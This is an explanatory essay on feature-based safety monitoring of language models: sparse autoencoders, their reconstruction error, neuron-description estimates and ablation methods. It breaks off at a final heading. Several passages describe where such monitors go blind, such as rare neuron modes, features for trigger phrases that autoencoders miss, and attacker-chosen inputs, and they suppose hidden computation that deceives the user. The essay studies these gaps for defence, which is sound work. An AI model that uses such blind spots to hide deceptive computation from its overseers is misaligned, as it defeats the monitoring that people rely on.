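# Should safety monitoring cover model components that resist functional description?

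## What feature-based monitoring reads and what it misses

Feature-based monitoring supervises an AI system through its internal activity. While a language model writes, a second program checks the network for recognisable patterns that researchers have tied to subjects such as deception or explosives, and raises an alarm when a worrying one appears. A check of the text alone would miss cases where an objectionable calculation produces innocent-looking text, as can happen. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output.

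A feature-based monitor covers only the patterns that somebody has named. Large networks also have parts that nobody can describe, and some of them clearly matter, because the output changes when researchers remove them. Whether this weakens the monitoring depends on what those parts do. They could carry out the computation the monitor is meant to catch, or they could do routine upkeep. Telling these apart requires some background, starting with how a language model computes.

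### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A language model handles text in word-pieces (short words, or fragments of longer ones) and predicts the next piece from the ones before it. For each word-piece it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and every layer reads the list, calculates something from it and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, one layer's work comes down to

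new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier word-pieces. The MLP, or feed-forward block, then processes each word-piece separately. Layers only add to a word-piece's list of numbers, so the list at any depth equals the starting list plus every contribution so far. Researchers can therefore study the contributions one at a time.

Inside the MLP, learned weights turn the list into a much longer one. A simple function then acts on each entry separately (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), and more weights convert the result back to a list of the original length. Each number in the long list is the activation of one neuron. More generally, an activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces on a given input. The residual stream's activation at a given layer, for example, is a list.

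### Features, and what is left over

A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents something people can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in code. Usually the pattern is a direction, and the activation moves along it when the named thing is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed that features seem rarely to have a neuron to themselves in large language models, where neurons tend to respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

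Their explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. A thousand neurons allow only a thousand perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature is rarely active, overlapping features seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were often active, but stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon, when they were rarely active.

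To pull overlapping features apart again, researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the f values are zero. The last term, e, is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the sum fails to reproduce. Training reduces the squared length of e while penalising the use of features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built SAEs with up to 34 million features for one layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 features were active on a typical word-piece. Training does not label the features, so people or another language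 model look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write down what those texts have in common.

Even a small e can contain information that a later layer depends on. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (10, 1), and an SAE has one feature along each axis, no constant, and can use only one feature at a time. It keeps the larger number and returns (10, 0), so e is (0, 1). The squared length of the activation is 10² + 1² = 101 and that of the error is 1, so the SAE misses 1/101 of the total, or about 1%. This is an excellent reconstruction by the usual measure. But if a unit in a later layer fires whenever the second number exceeds 0.5, it fires on the original activation and not on the SAE's version. The other 99% of the squared length doesn't affect this unit, which would still fire if the 10 were changed to 0.

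The example proves only a possibility, but it does show that the training objective measures the size of the error and not what later layers do with the missing part. In real SAEs, the missing part is also much larger than 1% (Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations), and it is not a single number.

### From features to an alarm

A working monitor runs the SAE on each word-piece as the model produces it, combines the activations of certain features into a score, and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor stops the model or calls in a human. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) describes such a system for detecting when a business assistant drifts off topic. A small classifier uses features from the last ten layers of small Gemma 3 models to assign each word-piece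 to one of seven topics. One version keeps a fixed 150 of the 16,384 features in each layer. *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies the idea to unsafe content, using existing public SAEs and no word-by-word labels.

Monitoring a model through its features has some advantages. A reviewer can understand why an alarm was raised. Barez and colleagues, for example, imagine a monitor that halts a reply because features for explosives are driving a feature for potassium nitrate. Features can also allow a smaller monitor. Mallagundla and Patel's classifiers had to be several times larger to perform as well on raw activations as they did on features. A feature dictionary can also reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for.

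Setting the alarm threshold is a separate problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor with a ranking score of 0.92, meaning that it would rank a problem case above a normal one in about 92% of pairs. The paper warns that a monitor with such a score can still be useless when the threshold is set to keep false alarms at a manageable rate. For example, if 100 conversations in a million are harmful, a monitor that catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 10,100 alarms, of which about 10,000 are false. A deception feature may add to the false alarms because it may fire as readily on a story about a liar as on a lie.

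Misses are harder to notice than false alarms, and adjusting the threshold cannot fix the kind of miss in the two-number example. The feature readings for (10, 1) and (10, 0) are identical, so any score calculated from them is also identical, even though the later unit behaves differently in the two cases. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) favours a single calibrated threshold for its simplicity, but concedes that a monitor's performance is limited by the quality of its signal.

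Monitoring can miss even a feature that is in the dictionary. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network whose true features were known and looked for dictionary entries that closely matched them in direction. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched entries never fired when their feature was present, compared with 17 of 22 in a badly trained one. This happened partly because the network stored some pairs of features as opposite directions along one line. An SAE's feature activations cannot go below zero, so an entry pointing one way stays at zero when the opposite feature is present. In the same test on GPT-2 small, a small, early language model, 1 of 7 matched entries never fired. That is too few matches to estimate a rate, but the failure does not seem confined to toy networks.

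### Ablation and causal importance

The components that monitoring doesn't read matter for safety only if they affect what the model does. The standard test is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with another value. If this noticeably changes the model's output, the component is causally important. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation over many texts, or its activation on another input, and the choice affects the result more than one might expect.

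*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while replacing a component's activations with those from the same sentence about Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the component carries information about the country. The swap cannot reveal information that the two sentences share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city. Setting the activations to zero removes the shared information too, but it forces the network into a state that it may never reach by itself, so some of the damage may come from that unusual state.

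How active a feature is says little about how much it affects the model's answer. Templeton and colleagues prompted Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ablated each active feature in turn. The features with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento, included ones for California and the Los Angeles Lakers, which ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. They admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it is enough to rule out skipping a component just because it is weakly active.

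### Three ways to resist description

A functional description is a short statement of what a component responds to and does, good enough to predict its activity or its effect. An undescribed component is a causally important neuron, direction or remainder for which nobody has such a description. Components lack descriptions for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes no description fits what a component responds to. A researcher collects the texts that activate it most and finds nothing in common. Superposition causes some of these cases, and a better dictionary of features may resolve them, but others may persist. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network trained on proteins might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet understood. The pattern would be regular but have no name, so a monitor that reports in human words could not describe it.

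A component can also have a label that fits the texts that suggested it but fails on new ones. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a description remains a hypothesis until someone has used it to predict activations on new inputs or the result of an ablation. They cite work on BERT, an older language model, in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which collection of texts they saw. Plausible labels are easy to find, even for directions picked at random. For monitoring, a label that fails on new texts is arguably worse than no label, because the component counts as covered.

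The remaining possibility is that the role belongs only to a group of components. Suppose the unit that fires when the second number exceeds 0.5 gets its 1 from three earlier components, which add 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Ablating any one leaves at least 0.6, so the unit still fires and each component looks unimportant. Ablating any two stops the unit from firing. The trio might then have a short, accurate description even though no single member has one. This could happen in real networks, where representations can spread over several attention heads or, as Templeton and colleagues suspect of many features, over several layers, and where some components take over when another fails.

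### Hidden computation or bookkeeping

Undescribed components may hide dangerous computation by carrying information about the current input that steers behaviour but that the named features don't capture. Barez and colleagues warn that an audit may pass a model whose dangerous behaviour arises in the unexamined part. Another possibility is that these components only keep the network running, handling scaling, default values and confidence, with the work spread thinly over many parts. If so, extending a monitor to them would add little safety and cause a fair number of false alarms.

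The two readings make different predictions, and the activation (10, 1) can illustrate either. Hidden computation should look like a case where the second number is 1 in the one text out of a thousand that contains some trigger phrase, and 0 otherwise. The number's average is then 0.001. Replacing the number with that average stops the later unit from activating on exactly the trigger texts and changes nothing else. A probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read one property directly from activations, would pick out the trigger texts perfectly from this number. The feature that the SAE kept would not help the probe.

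Suppose the second number stays close to 1 in every text, and the later unit uses it to keep other numbers on the right scale. Setting it to zero does harm on every text. Setting it to its average does almost none, because its exact value on any one text hardly matters, and a probe for deception applied to it does no better than chance. Real bookkeeping will vary more than this, because an SAE's constant b would absorb anything that never varies. Whatever is left in the error has to fluctuate, perhaps with how certain the next word is. Replacing it with its average should then change how confident the model's predictions are, but not which answer ranks first. If many components share the job, removing more of them should degrade the output gradually, with no single behaviour disappearing on its own.

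Probing and ablation can each mislead when used alone. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes find correlations, so a probe may succeed on information that later layers never use. A large ablation effect is consistent with both hidden computation and bookkeeping until someone checks which outputs changed and on which texts. The case for hidden computation needs a successful probe and a large ablation effect in the same component, with the change in behaviour tied to the information the probe detects. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence for bookkeeping than it looks, because it tests only for the property that someone thought to label.

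## How many neurons in language models still lack a description

Neurons are the easiest components to count, because a model has a fixed number of them and finding them doesn't require a second network. In 2023, researchers could describe very few of the neurons in language models. Estimates from late 2026, based on newer models and better tools, suggest that a few per cent of neurons lack a description. Other researchers dispute how much those estimates prove, and much of the dispute is about what a description must do to count.

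### How researchers score a description

After a language model has written a description of a neuron, such as "mentions of Colorado", a second model, the judge, makes predictions from the description without seeing the activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the common tests. In detection, the judge picks out the passages that contain an activating word-piece. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain words highlighted and decides whether those words activated the component. In simulation, the judge predicts the activation on every word-piece, and the score depends on how well the predictions correlate with the real values.

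A rather poor description can still get a high detection score. Suppose a neuron fires only on Colorado and its description is "US states". If the passages where the neuron doesn't fire are chosen at random, few of them will mention any state, so the judge will sort nearly all of them correctly. But given passages about Utah, the judge would wrongly predict that the neuron fires.

Another test checks whether a description captures the part of a neuron's activity that the model uses. Researchers ablate the neuron and record how much this raises the model's loss, the standard measure of how badly it predicts the next word-piece. They then replace the neuron's activations with the judge's simulated ones and measure how much of the increase disappears. If ablation raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and the simulated activations bring it back to 2.04, they have removed 60% of the increase. A description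 that is right only about the unimportant firings would remove very little of it, even with a decent correlation score.

### From 1.7% to about 90%

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) cites two results from 2023. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. At Anthropic, a human rater scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Results like these helped persuade researchers to train SAEs instead of studying neurons directly.

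Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has come to think the early verdict was wrong. The new estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and it counts "poles" instead of neurons. In current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A positive activation therefore adds the list and a negative one subtracts it, so each sign, or pole, can have its own job. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

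Even a few per cent of the poles in a large model is a large number. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, or 1,638,400 neurons and 3,276,800 poles. Two per cent of those poles is about 66,000, and four per cent is about 131,000. The estimate doesn't depend on ablating each pole, so some of these may have almost no causal effect. Those would not count as undescribed components in the sense that matters for monitoring, which also requires causal importance.

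Single neurons can have large effects in principle. *Neuron Persona Library*, a public catalogue, records how the smaller Qwen3-8B answered when asked who it was while each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron produced the reply "I am a smallpox virus." But the pushes were very large, between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream. They show what a neuron's output could do to the model if amplified, which is very different from what the neuron does on ordinary text.

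Cammarata's percentages come from what the essay calls preliminary audits, and they depend on how a neuron's job is defined. One neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Someone who counts the weak activations will find its job vaguer than someone who ignores them. Cammarata also describes neurons that grow offshoots during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The grouping makes sense given this history, but a reviewer who knew only the label "iy" would not know why the neuron had fired on "do it yourself".

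The essay attributes much of the earlier pessimism to weak tools and awkward architectures. For example, a tool that looked only at the preceding text made the Titanic neuron seem to have an unrelated second function, when the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. In an older image model, InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easily interpretable. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, Cammarata counts 99–100% of them as interpretable. This is good evidence that neurons are sometimes hard to interpret because of a model's architecture, but it is weaker evidence about language models, where no independent labelling study has yet tested the 90% figure.

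### Testing the claim on a newer model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, measures how well neuron descriptions work. Cammarata is one of its five authors, so it isn't an independent check on the essay. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in this design has many small MLP blocks, called experts. A router picks a few of them for each token, and one shared expert always runs.

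Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons the model needs at any moment. In each layer, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the other 3,776 to zero. They left the shared expert intact. Average loss rose by only 2.9%. The small increase is partly unsurprising, because setting a weak activation to zero hardly changes it, but thousands of these changes in every layer could have added up to a larger effect.

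Tigges and colleagues then sorted each neuron's firings by function. For each firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the result, and they grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. This is more useful than sorting by the text's topic, because passages that look unrelated may require the same calculation. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, with several unrelated jobs.

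Automated research agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model used them to predict when each neuron would fire. The judge could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and its simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion word-pieces, which would be unlikely if the descriptions only listed familiar examples.

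The 95% comes from the easy version of the detection test, which uses random passages as the alternative. The 73% is more impressive, but it is a percentage of the damage that a simulation could have repaired, not of all the damage. If a simulation could have repaired 80% of the damage, for example, the descriptions would have repaired about 58% of all the damage. The 73% also applies only where the neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by pointing out that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and that the strongest firings are also the easiest to describe.

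### What a neuron adds

A neuron can look incoherent from the texts that activate it and still do something simple. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream, using a tool called the J-lens to read the additions as words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on a question about password-cracking software and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

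Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's picture, but Cammarata's 2–4% is a share of poles, not of sampled cases, and a neuron that almost always adds one concept can still occasionally add two. The 1% also excludes additions that match no recognisable concept, so it doesn't measure how many neurons lack a description.

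The John neuron poses a mild problem for monitoring. A monitor that used only the description of the neuron's inputs would misreport what the neuron does, but adding a description of its output would fix this. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually takes many neurons, though these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A monitor would therefore need to read the neurons as a group, since an alarm on any one of them would not correspond to the fact.

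### Larger models need more neurons

The 7.8% in Tigges and colleagues' test comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each had to keep for loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning every neuron runs on every word-piece. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

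The number of neurons needed still rose in every family because the larger models have so many more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest and needs about 20 times as many per word-piece.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per word-piece | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
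| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These figures are consistent with the claim that most neurons have a description, since a model could need 286,000 neurons that are all easy to describe. But even a small undescribed share could amount to thousands of neurons. If 2–4% of the 187,000 neurons that the largest of these Qwen3 models needs were undescribed, roughly 3,700 to 7,500 undescribed neurons would be active on each word-piece. This estimate gives only the order of magnitude, because it uses Cammarata's percentage from a larger model in the same family and assumes that undescribed neurons are as common among the active neurons as among the rest.

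inneratom-ai also recounted the model that Goodfire tested. The published 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, all of whose neurons stayed on. With those included, the same procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and brings the share down to 12%, which is still half as much again as the headline figure.

Another objection is that a neuron in a mixture-of-experts model may look selective because it sees only the word-pieces that the router sends to its expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It didn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the word-piece itself, so the objection may not apply there.

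### Different ablations pick out different neurons

All of these counts depend on deciding which neurons matter, and the answer changes with the value that replaces the activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used averages. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are" against "The parent is". Their score was the model's preference for the correct verb form over the other one. To test a small group of neurons, or circuit, they held every other MLP neuron at its average and computed

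faithfulness = (score with the circuit only − score with all ablated) / (full model's score − score with all ablated)

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. A reverse test ablated the circuit and left everything else intact, to check that the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. It was about as small as a circuit built from SAE features, and it had no reconstruction error to account for.

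Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons carry the information that distinguishes singular from plural. The other neurons were not necessarily idle, since each still contributed its average, which the model may have needed.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how much the results of zero ablation and replacement with ordinary values can differ for the same neurons. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. On new questions, zeroing the selected neurons cut the preference by 24%. By the usual standards, this is convincing evidence that these neurons help the model recall capitals.

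But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values from other questions, or with their averages, the preference barely changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a median deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53, and the same neuron was the most important for all ten questions. So the answer depends on these neurons being on, but there is no sign that they contain anything about Paris or Stockholm. This fits the bookkeeping reading very well. Such neurons would also look important in a test like Tigges and colleagues', which removes neurons by setting them to zero, even though they may contain no information specific to the input.

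A second experiment by Yavuz had the opposite result. It used two-step riddles in three small models, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to his uncle Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz took 12 neurons and replaced their activations with the values from a question whose answer was the middle step. This made the models prefer the middle step, here Simba, in 28 of 32 riddles. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons in the same way never did. For a different set of neurons, chosen by zero ablation, substituting values from another riddle did about as much damage as setting the activations to zero. These neurons do carry content, and zero ablation alone could not have distinguished them from the constant ones in the capitals task.

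For many riddles, there was also no single group of neurons to describe. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 riddles, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results. A monitor that tracked only one subset might miss the same change when the other subset caused it.

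Yavuz also cites earlier evidence that networks can compensate for ablated components. Backup attention heads took over after researchers ablated the primary ones, and later layers made up for an ablated layer in what is known as the "Hydra effect". Ablating several components together can expose such backups, but the number of combinations to test doubles with each component added.

### Good scores on random networks

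A convincing description of a network does not prove that the network has learned anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that several interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They see the same weakness in the 2009 neuroscience demonstration that gave the paper its title. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" responses to the people's emotions because they had not corrected for the huge number of statistical tests.

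Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with weights replaced by random numbers. A language model then described features from both, and a judge scored the descriptions. In many settings, the trained and randomized models had similar scores, especially at larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced the input for each token with new random noise every time the token occurred.

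The likely reason is that a random network still passes on the structure of its input. A feature that fires on one word is easy to describe and predict, whether or not the network has been trained. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models but stayed simple in the random ones, a difference the description scores didn't reflect.

The experiment tested SAE features, so it can't refute results about neurons. But it suggests that Tigges and colleagues' 95% detection score should count for less than their 73% repair score. Heap and colleagues note that a random network predicts text so badly that it makes no sense to measure how much of its loss a replacement restores. A description can repair damage only if the network was doing something useful. Given Méloux and colleagues' warning about causal methods, repair still isn't proof that an explanation is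 correct, but it is harder to achieve by accident than detection.

### What a monitor could still miss

The unrepaired 27% might be harmless. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" may predict when a neuron fives but get the strength slightly wrong each time. This wouldn't affect a monitor, which reads the real activation and uses the description only to interpret it. But the shortfall could also come from a minority of firings that the description misses altogether, and an average doesn't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't distinguish a model in which every description repairs 73% of the damage from one in which most repair nearly all of it and the rest repair almost nothing.

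The worry is that a description may miss some of a neuron's firings. Tigges and colleagues report a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. A monitor that used the label "Colorado" would mistake a tornado firing for a mention of the state. That mistake is unlikely to harm anyone, but the same kind of mistake would matter if the common mode were harmless and the rare one were, say, part of a plan to deceive the user. The description would still score well, but the monitor would misread the firings it was built to catch.

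Descriptions can also easily miss rare modes. If a mode accounts for a fraction p of a neuron's strong firings, and the describing model is given n of them at random, the chance that none come from that mode is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 examples and a mode that makes up 1% of firings, the chance is about 37%. For a mode that makes up 0.1%, it is about 90%, and reducing it to 5% would take roughly 3,000 examples. Showing only the strongest firings makes a miss more likely if the rare mode is also a weak one.

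Weak activations present a similar problem. Removing most of them raises loss by an average of 2.9% over many texts, but an average can hide a large effect in a few places. If removing them tripled the loss on one word-piece in 10,000 and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only 0.02%. There is also some evidence that activations near the bottom of the range have specific uses. The activation function in these neurons shrinks negative inputs to small negative numbers instead of cutting them off at zero. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) reports that one group of highly entangled neurons uses these negative values to process syntax. Grammar matters little for safety, but the finding is evidence against assuming that these values do nothing.

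How rare a mode is depends on the texts, which an attacker can choose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, strings that make models malfunction, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. The request is reasonable because Goodfire's own agents wrote passages that drove neuron activations beyond any found in 10 billion word-pieces of text, so even a very large corpus doesn't cover everything a neuron can do. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on the inputs for which a safety monitor is most needed.

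Neurons can still be useful for monitoring. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But describing every neuron would still leave out part of the network. MLP neurons supply only some of what is in the residual stream, the list of numbers they write to, and Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that this is where features overlap. If that is right, researchers could have a good description of every neuron and still need something like an SAE to interpret the residual stream.

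## What sparse autoencoders leave out

A feature-based monitor reads the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds but not the SAE's reconstruction error, which later layers of the model still use. How much the monitor misses depends on what the error contains and how much it affects the model's behaviour.

### Measuring the error

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

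FVU = average squared length of the error / average squared distance of the activation from its mean

A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that always returned the mean activation would have an FVU of 1. Suppose an activation is (10, 0) on half of all texts and (12, 2) on the other half. The mean is (11, 1), and each text's activation lies at a squared distance of 1² + 1² = 2 from it. An SAE that gets the first number right but always returns 1 for the second makes a squared error of 1 on each text, so its FVU is 1/2. FVU compares the SAE's error with the error from always returning the mean, because an SAE could reproduce the mean using only its constant, b.

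Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, so their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was at most 0.35. Comparing such figures across papers is risky. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several quantities with no common scale.

### A surprisingly predictable error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error. They ran public SAEs on about 247,000 activations from each of several models, including two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, and tried to predict each error using a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. They fitted the weights on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

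The formula predicted about half of the variation in the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. Predicting only the error's squared length was easier, at 70% to 95% of the variation. Simpler predictors, such as the number of active features or the model's own loss, did much worse. The token's identity was a better predictor only in the first few layers.

We would expect the error's length to be predictable if the error consisted largely of features that the SAE had not learned. Suppose the SAE lacks two perpendicular features, which have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are present. The squared length of the error is then 0, 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present. Adding 2 times the first feature's strength to 3 times the second's gives exactly these values. Real features overlap and vary in strength, which makes the prediction less accurate but doesn't ruin it.

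Engels and colleagues also found that large and small SAEs mostly do worst on the same passages. They could predict a large SAE's squared error on each word-piece quite well by multiplying a small SAE's error by a single constant. Switching to a larger SAE would therefore reduce a monitor's overall error, but the error would mostly remain largest on the same passages.

### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

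Whether a linear formula can predict an SAE's error depends partly on how the SAE selects features. If an SAE always drops the second of two numbers, its error is always (0, second number), which a linear formula can predict. The SAE in the earlier two-number example can use only one feature at a time and keeps the larger number. Its error is (0, 1) on the activation (10, 1) but (1, 0) on (1, 10). The error always contains the smaller number, and no weighted sum of two numbers always equals the smaller one. The error is therefore nonlinear, even though the activation contains nothing complicated.

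To separate the two kinds, Engels and colleagues added their linear prediction of the error to the SAE's reconstruction. They called whatever was still missing the nonlinear error. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs that used about 60 features at a time, it stayed at about 0.122 of the variance regardless of dictionary size. The total fell as the number of features, W, grew, and they fitted this curve to it:

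FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

They attribute the shrinking term to absent features, which a larger dictionary would learn. The term is 2.708 × 0.0461 = 0.125 for 16,384 (2¹⁴) features and 2.708 × 0.0123 = 0.033 for 1,048,576 (2²⁰). The other 0.186 remains at any dictionary size and consists of a nonlinear error of 0.122 and a linear error of 0.064.

| Part of the error | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features |
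|---|---|---|
| Absent features | 0.125 | 0.033 |
| Linear error | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total FVU | 0.311 | 0.219 |

The curve fits the other results reasonably well. A linear formula should be able to predict the first two parts of the error, which make up 61% of it for the smaller SAE and 44% for the larger one. That agrees with the finding that about half of the error is predictable.

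Using 64 times as many features lowers the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only 0.09. By the same curve, reaching an FVU of 0.196 would take about 47 million features, and adding more could never bring it below 0.186. If this limit is real, any monitor that reads about 60 features at a time will miss nearly a fifth of the variance in that layer.

But the floor is an extrapolation, shown with dotted lines on their chart, and it applies to one layer and one level of sparsity. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear error, and larger dictionaries seemed to do the same in some other layers. *The Geometric Wall*, a study of 844 SAEs for Gemma models, found that the effect of dictionary size varies so much between layers that no single scaling law describes it. The 0.186 is best treated as a reason for caution about one common design.

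### What each part might contain

Content about the case at hand is most likely to be in the features an SAE has not learned. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah noted that an SAE with 13 million features had learned some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such things, the model has at least a hundred times as many features of this kind as the SAE found, and Olah suspected that memorised text might add many more. SAEs learn common features first, so a feature for a rare trigger phrase is the kind they would miss, as the hidden-computation reading requires.

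An SAE trained on a single subject may leave out less. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs had a smaller reconstruction error, and less of it was linearly predictable, which suggests that they had learned features the general ones lacked. A developer who knows which subject a monitor must cover could train an SAE on that subject, though this is less useful against dangers that nobody has thought of.

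Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of an existing SAE's error and another on the nonlinear part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left a larger fraction of variance unexplained (0.59 against 0.54), and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both results would be expected if the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features, but the differences are small.

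Engels and colleagues ran a more revealing test on synthetic data. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations, so they knew every true feature. Noise added to the SAE's output showed up mostly as nonlinear error, while noise added to the activations showed up mostly as the linear error that never goes away. This suggests that much of the nonlinear error could come from the SAE inaccurately estimating features it already has, while the lasting linear error comes from something spread over many directions. But a similar test on random vectors didn't work as expected, so this interpretation depends on how closely the synthetic data resembled real activations.

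If the SAE is selecting its features poorly, a more careful selection should help. Engels and colleagues tried a slower search over the same dictionary, which cut the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. This doesn't refute the idea, because the limit on active features can itself produce nonlinear error. In the two-number example, the SAE's selection is already the best possible under that limit, but its error is still nonlinear because it can keep only one number.

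### What the error does to the output

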